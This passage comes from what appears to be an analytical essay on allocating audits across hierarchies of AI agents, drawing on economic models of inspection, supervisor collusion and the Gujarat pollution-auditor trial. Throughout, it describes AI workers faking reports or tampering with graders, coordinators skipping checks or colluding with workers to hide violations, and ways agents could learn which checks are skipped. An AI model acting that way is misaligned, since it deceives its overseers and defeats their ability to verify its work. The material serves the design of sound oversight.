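Their main result is that the agents' behaviour always has a simple form. There is a cut-off, and everyone whose honest payment is above it tells the truth. Everyone below it lies, and makes whichever false claim has the highest value after the expected penalty. Checking one kind of claim more heavily than the others therefore wastes checks, because the liars just make a different claim. The best rates make the false claims almost equally attractive:

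audit rate = (payment for the claim − *u*) / penalty for the claim

where *u* is what a liar can expect. The algorithm goes through each possible cut-off, each claim the liars might make, and values of *u* just inside the range that keeps that cut-off in place. It works out the worst outcome for each combination and keeps the best. With *m* kinds of claim, there are only about *m*² combinations. The candidate rates don't depend on how many people are in each situation, so an agency that doesn't know this can still learn over many rounds which candidate works best.

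In general, no exactly optimal audit rate exists. In an example with two kinds of claim, lying and telling the truth are equally attractive when the rate is exactly 25%. In the worst case, everyone lies at that rate, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. If the rate is slightly above 25%, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is close to 1.875.

A fixed number of checks is also weaker against many agents than a fixed rate, because when more workers make the same false claim, each of them is less likely to be checked. With the three reports above and 1,000 tasks, a budget of 50 checks or fewer can't rule out an equilibrium in which every worker claims its work is finished and tested. An overseer who suspects that many workers might change their behaviour at once should keep some checks in reserve.

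The slides list finite groups of agents and imperfect checks as future work, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied directly to a checker that misses 20% of violations. But false claims move to unchecked reports even when checks are imperfect.

### Rates that depend on the track record

It seems natural to check a worker more often after it has been caught. Economists became interested in this in the 1980s because many firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In a 1988 model by Harrington, the regulator divides firms into a good group and a bad group, and inspects the bad group more often and fines it more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the bad group, and a firm in the bad group that is found obeying them has some chance of moving back.

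A firm in the bad group that obeys the rules avoids the fine and also gains a chance of returning to the good group. It may therefore obey even when obeying costs more than the expected fine, an effect economists call *leverage*. Oddly, firms with moderate costs break the rules while in the good group and obey them while in the bad group.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that this arrangement saves no inspections if the goal is full compliance. A firm that always complies is never moved to the bad group, so only the expected fine in the good group can make it comply. The arrangement does save inspections when the regulator accepts some violations. The scheme that then needs the fewest inspections moves firms into the target group at random, never inspects the others, and lets a firm out only after it passes an inspection.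 This scheme isn't feasible when the target compliance rate or the cost of complying is too high.

In the example at a penalty of 10, a scheme of this kind with an 11.5% audit rate in the target group could keep workers honest on about 870 tasks with 100 checks, compared with 780 when the two groups are fixed. This assumes that workers value later tasks almost as much as the present one. If they care only about the present task, the number falls to 780. Even if they do value later tasks, adding 28 checks would be a simpler way to keep them honest on the rest.

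People respond to leverage, but less than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's model on 114 students. In one condition, obeying cost 200, while the expected fine in the bad group was only 150. When a clean inspection gave a 10% chance of returning to the good group, theory predicted that everyone in the bad group would break the rules, but only 49% of their choices were violations. When the chance was 90%, theory predicted no violations, but 37% of choices were violations. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs.

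A 1984 model by Greenberg adds a third group for habitual offenders, which nobody can leave. This can greatly reduce violations because the threat is permanent. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspections sometimes find violations at firms that obeyed, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. In the example, suppose that a single flag led to permanent checks on everything a worker did. At a 10% audit rate, half of all honest workers would be under permanent checks within about 35 days. If the overseer uses a group like this, a person should confirm each flag, and workers should have a way to leave the group.

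AI workers also fit these models badly. The threat of more checks later has little effect on a worker that will shut down before they happen, and the next instance usually has no memory of the last one's record. Training often doesn't make up for this, because rewards typically cover one task or episode and don't depend on what happens to later copies. A bad record can also be lost when someone replaces the worker with a new instance of the same model.

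For these reasons, the overseer should keep a record for something that lasts, such as the model, its instructions or the type of task. A confirmed violation by one worker should then lead the overseer to check every copy of that worker more often. This may not deter violations, but it directs checks to where they are likely. New models and new instructions should start at the higher rate, because a record without violations is not evidence of compliance if no checks have been made.

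For short-lived workers, checking past tasks after a violation works better than checking future ones. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment in which people complied more when a detected violation led to audits of their past returns than when it led to audits of future ones. People facing future audits could be honest until the audits were over. An overseer with complete logs can audit the past by checking the rest of a worker's tasks after a flag. At a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 10, and ignoring false alarms, a worker that takes one shortcut a day still has a net gain of 0.2 on average. A worker that takes two has a net loss of about 0.8, because it gains 2 but faces an expected penalty of about 2.8. If each of the 100 workers took one shortcut a day, though, the follow-ups would use about 65 extra checks, more than it would take to raise everyone's audit rate to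 the threshold.

### Risk scores and a minimum random rate

Many real inspectors use a risk score, which uses past cases and the features of the work to predict where violations are most likely. Targeting checks this way usually catches more violations per check than random selection. It is less clear that targeting deters more violations, and in the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, random and targeted audits improved the model about equally per audit.

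A score based on past violations can also undermine deterrence. If tedious tasks get enough checks to deter every shortcut, they produce no confirmed violations. Their risk score then falls, the overseer moves the checks elsewhere, and shortcuts become worthwhile again. The score should therefore measure how tempting a violation would be without checks (*g*), rather than how often violations have been found.

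Unchecked work has the opposite problem. It produces no flags, so a low score is never corrected. Classes that look safe still need some random checks, both to find out whether they are safe and because false reports and shortcuts tend to move to wherever there are no checks, as Das and colleagues show.

The minimum rate can be too low to deter every violation and still show the overseer that it has misjudged a class of tasks. Suppose the overseer checks 2% of the 700 routine tasks, or 14 a day. At a penalty of 20, this deters only violations with gains below about 0.3. But if every task contains a violation, the checks will catch about 11 on the first day. If one task in ten contains a violation, they will catch about one a day, which is enough for the overseer to notice the problem within a week or two and raise the rate.

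With three classes, a penalty of 20 and a budget of 100 checks, the overseer could set each class's check rate 50% above its threshold, which would use about 75 checks. It could then draw the other 25 at random from all 1,000 tasks.

| Class | Threshold | With 50% margin | With random checks added | Deters gains up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 6.4% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 1.9 |
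| Tedious | 25.6% | 38.5% | 41.0% | 6.4 |

The random checks help most with routine tasks, where they double the audit rate. This is useful because there are so many routine tasks that misjudging their gain would do a lot of harm. The overseer can still estimate the overall violation rate from the sample.

The random draw should ignore risk scores and class labels. If workers began to label all 100 tedious tasks as routine, the 4.9% rate would be far too low to deter shortcuts in them. Checks at that rate would still catch about four shortcuts a day, and a sudden run of violations in routine work would give the overseer reason to examine the labels.

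## Dividing checks between coordinators and workers

In the calculations so far, only the overseer checks anything, but coordinators usually review their workers' output too. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reprints the instructions for one coordinating agent, which tell it to audit its subagents strictly and to mark a task complete only after validating the result. An overseer who could rely on such reviews would need to make far fewer checks.

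The overseer can choose between two kinds of check. A *direct check* examines a worker's output and bypasses the coordinator. A *recheck* examines work that a coordinator has reported as checked, to find out whether the coordinator checked it.

### The two-level calculation

At a penalty of 20, direct checks alone deter violations at a rate of 6.4%, which takes 64 checks a day and costs $641.

Suppose the coordinators say that they check a random 40% of tasks, or 400 a day. Their checks are less thorough than the overseer's, with a detection rate of 0.6 and the same false-alarm rate of 0.02. If they do what they say, a violation earns a worker 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 20, or −3.8, on average, and honest work earns −0.16. Workers then stay honest without any checks by the overseer. Coordinators could deter violations by checking only about 8.6% of tasks.

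But coordinators are tempted to approve work without examining it. Suppose a skipped check gains a coordinator 0.5, and the penalty is 20 if a recheck reports it. If rechecks recognise skipped checks as reliably as direct checks recognise violations, the threshold formula gives a recheck rate of

0.5 / ((0.8 − 0.02) × 20) = 3.2%

The overseer therefore has to recheck 3.2% of the 400 claimed checks, or about 13 a day. This costs $128, a fifth of the cost of direct checks alone.

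| Plan | Checks per day at a penalty of 20 | Checks per day at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct checks only | 64 | 128 |
| Rechecks only | 13 | 26 |
| Enough of both that either would be sufficient | 77 | 154 |

A recheck protects more tasks than a direct check because it supports many other checks. At the threshold, one recheck keeps coordinators honest on about 31 checks, which protect 78 tasks, while one direct check protects about 16 tasks. This difference matters most at a penalty of 10, where direct checks alone would exceed the budget of 100. The best plan without coordinators left 220 tasks unchecked and full of violations, while 26 rechecks could keep workers honest on all 1,000 tasks.

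The comparison treats the coordinators' own checks as free, which is reasonable if they would review the work anyway. Otherwise, the saving of $513 a day disappears once a coordinator's check costs more than $1.28. An overseer who pays for these checks should ask for fewer of them. At 8.6%, the lowest rate that deters workers, coordinators make 86 checks a day and the overseer needs to make about three rechecks. This is cheaper than direct checks as long as a coordinator's check costs less than about $7.

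Fewer checks also mean fewer false alarms. If coordinators check 40% of tasks, an honest worker gets a false flag every 12 or 13 days, compared with every 78 days under direct checks. But the higher rate leaves room for coordinators to skip some checks.

Delegation may also help an overseer who struggles to keep checking when the checks find nothing. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares an employer who monitors a worker personally with one who hires a supervisor. The supervisor has no better tools than the employer, and neither can commit to monitoring. Delegation is still profitable, partly because it lets the employer commit to a wider range of wages. In the example, the overseer would still have to keep a promise to check, but only 13 times a day instead of 64.

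### Finding out whether a coordinator really checked

All of this assumes that a recheck can show whether the coordinator did its own checking. This is hard to show, because a recheck of honest work finds nothing wrong even if the coordinator skipped its check.

Suppose a recheck examines only the worker's output, and 1% of tasks contain a violation. The recheck will find a violation in 0.8% of the tasks that coordinators approved without looking, and in about 0.3% of the tasks they checked, since their checks miss 40% of violations. That small difference is the only evidence of skipping. Even if the overseer rechecked all 400 tasks, skipping a check would gain a coordinator 0.5 and add less than 0.1 to its expected penalty. Rechecking everything would deter skipping only if more than 5% of tasks contained violations, and rechecking 100 tasks a day would deter it only if more than 21% did.

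If workers are always honest, coordinators have no reason to check, and once they stop, workers have no reason to be honest. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for mismatches, Bob can report one every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either.

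In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to know what to report. The US airport security agency similarly tests its inspectors, for example by superimposing images of bombs on their screens.

Seeded faults can serve the same purpose in the hierarchy. A coordinator that approves everything without checking misses every seeded fault, while one that checks finds 60% of them. If the penalty for each miss is 20, checking a task with a seeded fault saves the coordinator 12 on average. Skipping a check gains it 0.5, so about 4.2% of the tasks that coordinators claim to have checked must contain a seeded fault to offset that gain, or 17 a day across the hierarchy.

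Coordinators that check properly will still miss about seven of the 17, and it seems harsh to penalise them for that. A bonus of 20 for each seeded fault they find gives the same incentive without punishing honest misses. The overseer must then penalise wrong flags too, or a coordinator could collect every bonus by flagging everything. Rahman points out that the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the seeded fault. The overseer's software can prevent this by inserting the fault after the worker has finished.

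Records can also expose skipped checks by showing whether the coordinator opened the files and ran the tests, but only if something other than the coordinator keeps them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that reads only what the agent itself produces. Such a monitor can't detect a result the agent invented without running the tool, because there is no real result to compare it with. The overseer's system should therefore log every tool call and keep the workers' original output. The instructions in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* tell the coordinator to compress raw output into short summaries, and a recheck would have little to examine if it had only those summaries.

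Kessler, in *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships*, gives another reason to protect the records. In the paper's model, dishonest supervisors impose an extra cost on the employer only if they can falsify evidence. If they can only hide it, sufficiently accurate monitoring prevents that cost.

Even a genuine record doesn't show that the coordinator paid attention, because the coordinator might open every file and approve them all without examining them. Logs are an easy way to catch checks that never happened, and seeded faults catch careless ones, so it makes sense to use both.

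The overseer doesn't have to detect every shortcut in checking, though. Rahman argues that if a monitor's shortcut can't be distinguished from real monitoring, whatever the workers do, then it must catch the workers' violations just as well. A coordinator is therefore doing its job if it finds as many faults of every kind as full checking would, with half the effort. A coordinator that only reruns tests may not meet this standard, because it could miss tampered graders even if it finds all the skipped tests.

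Coordinators should also report before anyone knows how the work turned out. Le Bihan and Landa (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, model a chain in which each overseer decides whether to investigate and then whether to keep or dismiss the agent below. If the overseers see the outcome first, none of them investigates, because they can base their decisions on the outcome with no effort. A coordinator that sees the results of an automatic test suite before it reports could likewise rely on those results instead of checking the work itself.

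### When coordinators skip some of their checks

The rechecks don't have to prevent every skipped check, because a 40% rate is much higher than necessary. At a penalty of 20, workers stay honest even if coordinators make only 22% of the checks they claim, chosen at random. At a penalty of 10, coordinators have to make 43%.

This holds only if workers can't tell which checks their coordinator will skip. Suppose three coordinators make every check they claim and one makes none. A worker that doesn't know which kind of coordinator it has faces an average check rate of 30% and stays honest, but one that knows its coordinator never checks takes every shortcut. If all the workers under that coordinator know, the overseer loses $50,000 a day on their 250 tasks.

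Workers could easily find out. One of them might take a shortcut, see the coordinator approve it and take more. Or it might copy a teammate's successful shortcut, as agents often did in Vaid's experiments.

If the overseer doesn't know which coordinator is skipping checks, it needs 64 direct checks a day across all four groups to keep informed workers honest. That eliminates the saving, and the 13 rechecks are extra work. But rechecks that can detect skipping will soon identify the coordinator. One that skips all 100 of its daily checks has about a 93% chance of being flagged on the first day, while an honest coordinator is falsely flagged about every 16 days. Once the overseer knows which coordinator is skipping, it can make 16 direct checks a day in that group until it replaces the coordinator. With the rechecks, that makes 29 checks a day, so more than half of the saving remains.

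A coordinator may also skip checks selectively, checking the quick tasks but not the tedious ones, where workers are most tempted to cut corners. The overseer's software should therefore choose which tasks the coordinators check and spread the rechecks over every class of task.

Relying on coordinators saves $513 a day in the example, which is small compared with what could go wrong. If a coordinator's workers all take shortcuts whenever it stops checking, the saving is worthwhile only if each coordinator stops checking on fewer than about one day in 390. At a penalty of 20, the budget covers both kinds of check at their thresholds, so the overseer should pay for both.

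### Adding more levels

A large job may need coordinators of coordinators. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, studied whether supervision limits how large a firm can grow. In their model, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, and anyone they catch idling loses pay for the idle time. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that supervision sets no limit here because the arrangement that keeps workers working also keeps supervisors supervising, so the owner can repeat it at every level. This result requires that subordinates not know when someone will check them. If they know, they work only at those times, and the owner's own time limits the size of the firm.

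The effect is strong in a large hierarchy, such as one that handles 100,000 tasks a day, a hundred times as many as the example. Direct checks alone would take about 6,400 a day, and rechecks of coordinators about 1,280. If senior coordinators made those 1,280 rechecks and the overseer rechecked 3.2% of them, the overseer would make 41 checks a day.

Each level is also another place where checking can stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each step in a chain of agents loses 3% of what the user intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten loses about 26%. The same arithmetic applies to checking. Suppose an agent at any middle level has a 5% chance of having stopped checking, and every worker below it then takes shortcuts. With one middle level, 5% of workers are effectively unsupervised. This rises to about 10% with two levels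 and about 23% with five.

An extra level would therefore be a poor bargain in the original hierarchy of 1,000 tasks. A senior coordinator would save the overseer about $124 a day in rechecks. If its failure led every coordinator to stop checking and every worker to take shortcuts, the loss would be $200,000 a day, so the senior coordinator would have to fail on fewer than one day in 1,600 to be worth adding.

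Checking becomes more reliable when several agents examine the same work independently, but less reliable when each one depends on a report from the agent below. Suppose a coordinator and the overseer both examine a task, and a violation has a 40% chance of getting past the coordinator and a 20% chance of getting past the overseer. The chance that it gets past both is only 8%, provided that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to keep some direct checks however many levels there are.

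In Qian's (1994) *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, losses at different levels multiply. Mookherjee explains that each supervisor's effort multiplies the firm's revenue in this model, so if everyone works a little less than fully, revenue shrinks toward zero as the number of levels grows. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why supervisors' effort matters beyond its effect on the people they supervise. AI coordinators' effort matters in other ways because they also split up the job, write the instructions and merge the results, so a careless coordinator can ruin the work of honest workers. Checks of coordinators should cover these tasks as well as their reviews.

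In Qian's best hierarchy, effort and pay both fall from top to bottom. Cursor similarly uses its most capable models as planners. Le Bihan and Landa find that adding an overseer to a chain can improve the worker's effort, but only under certain conditions. One intermediate overseer has a limited effect. A second can help by making the threat to dismiss a lazy worker more credible, and more overseers help as long as the top one is still unsure enough about the outcome to investigate.

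*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies this kind of economics to AI. A supervising agent chooses how much to spend on monitoring, and nobody else can see its choice. Its bonus depends on a measure of the team's performance, and more monitoring makes that measure less noisy. The supervisor is risk-averse, so it monitors to make its pay steadier.

Ray finds that a supervisor is worth having when performance is moderately hard to measure. A mechanical monitor is enough when measurement is accurate, and motivating the supervisor costs too much when measurement is very noisy. As measurement gets noisier, the designer should respond mainly by shrinking the team, rather than by changing its incentives. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should manage the best workers.

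These results need testing before anyone relies on them, since the paper contains mathematics and simulations but no experiments with real agents. The bigger problem is that a supervisor indifferent to risk would not monitor in this model. Ray argues that AI agents may avoid risk because a very low payoff could use up an agent's budget and shut it down. But training gives an AI agent little reason to prefer steady rewards, so an overseer shouldn't expect a coordinator to check its workers just because its reward depends on the team's results.

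### Penalties when a fault passes several levels

Suppose a worker reports a test it never ran, its coordinator approves the report, a senior coordinator approves the result, and a direct check finds the fault. If the overseer splits one penalty of 20 equally among the three agents, each loses less than 7. The worker's threshold then rises from 6.4% to 19%, so the overseer needs three times as many checks.

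It is better to give each agent the full penalty for its own violation. The worker made a false report, and the coordinator may have claimed a check it never did. If the coordinator did check but missed the worker's violation, it doesn't deserve the same penalty, since 40% of violations get past a genuine check. The miss should still count towards the overseer's estimate of that coordinator's detection rate.

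*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that penalises an agent whenever another agent fails at a task the first one delegated. This encourages coordinators to choose workers carefully, but it does little to make them check those workers when violations are rare, for the same reason that rechecking output alone does little.

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies penalties for agents that see unsafe work and stay silent. The agents share a reward for completed tasks, and any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it. An auditor picks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent, even if another witness reported the task, so agents cannot avoid their duty to report by leaving it to others.

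A team that already stays silent may not learn to report, even when reporting would pay best. Suppose each task has *k* witnesses that all use the same policy and each stay silent with probability *P*. The team's expected reward is

*B* × *P*^*k* − *D* × *P*

where *B* is the total reward for the unsafe tasks and *D* is the total expected cost of silence. Reporting everything is better than staying silent once *D* is larger than *B*. But when everyone is silent, a small increase in reporting makes all *k* witnesses more likely to stop a task, so the team loses rewards *k* times as fast. Gradual training then leads away from silence only if *D* is larger than *k* × *B*. With four witnesses, the expected penalties may have to be four times as large to retrain a silent team as to make reporting the best policy.

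Casheekar and Tangirala tested this by training small neural networks. With the same audits, putting the witnesses of each task in separate networks reduced unsafe completions by 34 percentage points compared with mixing them. Even so, only 9 of 48 runs brought unsafe completions below 1% while completing at least 90% of the legitimate tasks. Another plan concentrated enough audits on one group to make it report regardless of what the others did, then moved on to the next. This reduced unsafe completions by 42 percentage points compared with a plan that used the same budget but considered only whether silence was more rewarding than reporting.

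These were one-step games without a chain of command, but they suggest that penalties at the threshold may be too small to retrain a model that runs at every level of a hierarchy and has learned to let faults through.

Assigning penalties also requires a record of who did what. *Auditable Agents* (2026) scans six well-known open-source agent projects and concludes that such projects usually don't record enough for auditing. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that every agent sign its outputs and its decisions to delegate, so that an outside auditor can trace them to the agent responsible. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires signatures from both the agent that delegates a task and the one that receives it, so someone who steals a worker's key can't pretend that a coordinator gave the order. Signed reports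 still need rechecks, because a signature shows who made a claim, not whether it's true.

### Where direct checks do the most good

A direct check is most useful where nothing else would reveal bad work. Eidenbenz and Schmid, in *Combinatorial Agency with Audits*, study agents that work on a joint project and receive payment only if it succeeds. The employer audits some of them at random and pays nothing to those it catches slacking. To make an agent work, the employer has to offer

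cost of effort / (success rate with effort − success rate without effort × (1 − audit rate))

If one slacking agent always ruins the project, the success rate without effort is zero, so the audit rate has no effect and audits waste money. Audits help when the project can succeed even if an agent slacks.

Suppose a project succeeds only if every agent's part does, and each part succeeds 75% of the time with effort and 25% without it. If an audit costs half as much as an agent's effort, the employer should audit about 45% of the agents. If an audit costs more than three-quarters as much as the effort, the employer should audit none. But if slacking only lowers an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%, audits can be worthwhile even when each one costs up to about 340 times as much as the effort.

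A worker whose code won't run needs little checking, because the failure is obvious. But the job may still look finished when a worker skips a test, and it always looks finished when a coordinator skips a check of honest work.

Work that other agents build on also deserves more checks, at least for catching mistakes. In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed number of audits among the steps of jobs done by teams of language-model agents, giving priority to agents that had gone a long time without an audit and to outputs that many later steps depended on. In each team, 20% of the agents had instructions to introduce errors.

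On a set of reasoning problems, the faulty agents lowered accuracy from 92% to 39%. Auditing 40% of the eligible outputs restored it to 86%, compared with 82% for the same number of random audits. On research-planning tasks, the score was 0.90, compared with 0.82 for random audits. Auditing everything raised accuracy on the reasoning problems to 89% but did not change the research-planning score. It also produced false alarms in 12% to 16% of clean runs, compared with 5% to 6% with 40% audited.

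The faulty agents followed fixed instructions, so the experiment measures how well audits catch and repair errors but not whether they deter misbehavior. An agent that knew the priority rule might misbehave just after an audit. An overseer could use the rule for some of its direct checks but should keep the rest random.

### Setting the allocation

No published study appears to have tested how to divide checking between direct checks and rechecks in a real hierarchy of AI agents that could respond to the checks. *BRA-Audit* comes closest, but nobody in that experiment rechecked the auditors. Zhang and colleagues also tested their gated auditor on two simulated multi-agent systems. It caught all ten attacks in each and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than a full audit. However, suspicious actions triggered those audits, so the results don't show how often to check at random.

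The following procedure therefore rests on theory and needs testing on each hierarchy:

1. Test the rechecks. Have coordinators skip 50 checks on purpose, mix these with genuine ones, and count how many the rechecks report. If they miss most of them, add independent logs or seeded faults first, because rechecks that can't recognise a skipped check won't keep coordinators honest.

2. Pay for rechecks next. At a penalty of 20, the threshold with a 50% margin is 4.8% of the 400 claimed checks, or about 19 a day. Draw them from every coordinator and every class of task, and include work that the coordinator flagged as well as work that it approved.

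3. Spend the rest of the budget on direct checks. The remaining 81 checks cover 8.1% of tasks, which is enough to deter workers even if their coordinator checks nothing. At a penalty of 10, the rechecks take about 38 checks and leave 62. A direct rate of 6.2% is too low to deter workers on its own, but it means that coordinators can skip 78% of their checks, instead of 57%, before violations begin to pay.

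4. Revise the split as results come in. If direct checks find more violations in one coordinator's approved work than its measured detection rate can explain, move direct checks to that group and recheck the coordinator more often. Even if the rechecks find nothing for weeks, keep them at the threshold or above.

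## Preventing collusion and shared errors between levels

Rechecks save money only if coordinators report the violations they find and the overseer's checker catches some of the ones they miss. But a coordinator may hide a violation it finds because doing so benefits both itself and the worker. It may also check honestly but miss the same violations as the overseer's checker.

### When both sides gain from silence

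*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) argues that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce supervision and communication. A coordinator and a worker have a reason to form such a coalition whenever a report would leave the two of them worse off overall than silence would.

Suppose a coordinator in the example finds a violation that carries a penalty of 20. If it reports the violation, the worker loses 20. If it stays silent, the overseer's 81 direct checks and 19 rechecks a day still have about a 10% chance of exposing the violation, in which case both agents lose 20. The pair therefore loses 4 on average if the coordinator stays silent, which is 16 less than if it reports.

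A human worker could share that gain by paying the coordinator a bribe. An AI worker has no money, but it could do some of the coordinator's tedious tasks or keep quiet about the checks the coordinator skipped. If the coordinator is rewarded more when its team finishes more tasks, the worker doesn't need to offer anything, because the coordinator already benefits from staying silent.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport a check from a payment not to check at all. The overseer can see from a log that a coordinator never opened the files, but the log looks normal if the coordinator examined the work and then hid the result. Seeding the work with faults can expose both kinds of collusion, provided that neither agent can tell that the overseer planted them.

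Collusion is much more dangerous under some plans than others. Making 81 direct checks a day is enough to deter workers, even if a coordinator would hide what it found. An overseer who makes only 13 rechecks a day and no direct checks will find only about 1% of hidden violations. The pair's expected loss is then about 0.4 per violation, less than the 1 that the worker gains, so the $513 saving depends on coordinators and workers not colluding. At a penalty of 10, the budget can't pay for enough direct checks to deter workers, and the overseer needs another way to prevent collusion.

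### Rewards for reporting

One remedy is to reward the coordinator for each confirmed violation it reports. In the example, the reward must be at least 16, or the pair still does better by staying silent. It must also be below 19, because above that the worker could commit a violation on purpose, the coordinator could report it, and the two could share a reward larger than their combined loss.

A heavier penalty for workers makes collusion harder to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) find in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor. If the worker's penalty in the example increases to 50, the smallest reward that prevents silence rises from 16 to 43. The overseer could instead punish the coordinator more heavily for hiding violations, but that penalty would have to be at least 180 and would have all the problems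 of rare, severe penalties.

Higher pay may also keep supervisors honest if they could lose it. Becker and Stigler argued in 1974 that better-paid agents will be less corrupt if somebody supervises them. A later study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. Paying coordinators well would therefore not remove the need for rechecks.

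*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) uses a second supervisor to make collusion harder. Suppose two coordinators examine the same task and find a violation. The worker has 20 to lose, so it can offer each of them at most 10 to stay silent. If their reports disagree, the truthful one earns 12 and the other loses 12.

| | The other coordinator reports | The other coordinator stays silent |
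|---|---|---|
| This coordinator reports | 0 | 12 |
| This coordinator stays silent | −2 | 10 |

Reporting pays better whatever the other coordinator does. But this doubles the number of coordinator checks, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the second supervisor could come only some of the time, after the first has reported nothing wrong. Under reasonable limits on rewards and penalties, this fails if supervisors always know or never know whether they are first or second. It works if the employer sometimes tells the second supervisor its position and the worker can't tell when. A supervisor who knows it is second also knows that the first has hidden something, so it will demand a larger bribe than the worker, who has already paid once, can profitably offer.

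The scheme fails if the supervisors can talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly. The scheme is therefore a bad fit for four coordinators that exchange messages for months on one job.

Competition law sets cartel members against each other by offering immunity to the first one that confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a European truck cartel, which the manufacturer MAN revealed, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion. They propose similar leniency for AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that report later. A worker could then escape its penalty by reporting that its coordinator had knowingly approved a violation. The worker should still lose what it gained from the violation, because otherwise it could take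 shortcuts freely and confess afterwards.

### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

The most useful evidence on how to keep checkers honest comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to submit yearly emissions audits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator for two years to test a different arrangement.

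Under the old system, auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, less than it cost to take the required readings, so auditors apparently skipped some readings and made up the numbers.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with these changes:

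- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings it would cover.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

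The researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

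The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the trial can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties, since an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty only when a reading was far above the limit. The regulator took its most severe actions, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in over 70% of cases where a reading was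 more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once. The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

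### What carries over to AI coordinators

Random assignment applies most directly to AI agents. An agent that can choose its reviewer, or ask for another review after a bad one, is like a plant that can choose its own auditor. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of violations, an agent that can try three reviewers has a 78% chance of getting at least one to approve a violation. The overseer's software should choose the reviewer at random and keep the first verdict unless new evidence appears.

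In the example, the software could send each of the 400 coordinator checks a day to one of the three coordinators that didn't assign the task. A worker that colluded with one of them would still face honest checks on about 27% of its tasks. If it colluded with two, it would face honest checks on 13%, still above the 8.6% needed to deter it. But a coordinator from another team has to learn what the task was for. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and the same compromise makes sense for complicated code.

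To apply the principle of central payment to AI agents, a coordinator's reward for checking shouldn't depend on whether the team it checks finishes on time, and its computing budget for checks should be separate from the budget for the work. With a shared budget, skipping a check leaves more computing for the work. The checking budget also has to be large enough for a proper check, as the fee was in Gujarat.

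The trial's back-checks correspond to rechecks, but their 20% rate was about four times the rate planned for the example, so the trial is not evidence that the lower rate would be enough. Payment for accuracy only works on a coordinator if the overseer can change its training reward or give it something else it responds to. Gujarat's auditors may also have behaved better because they wanted more work from the scheme later, an incentive that a coordinator lacks if it shuts down at the end of the job.

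### When two checkers miss the same violations

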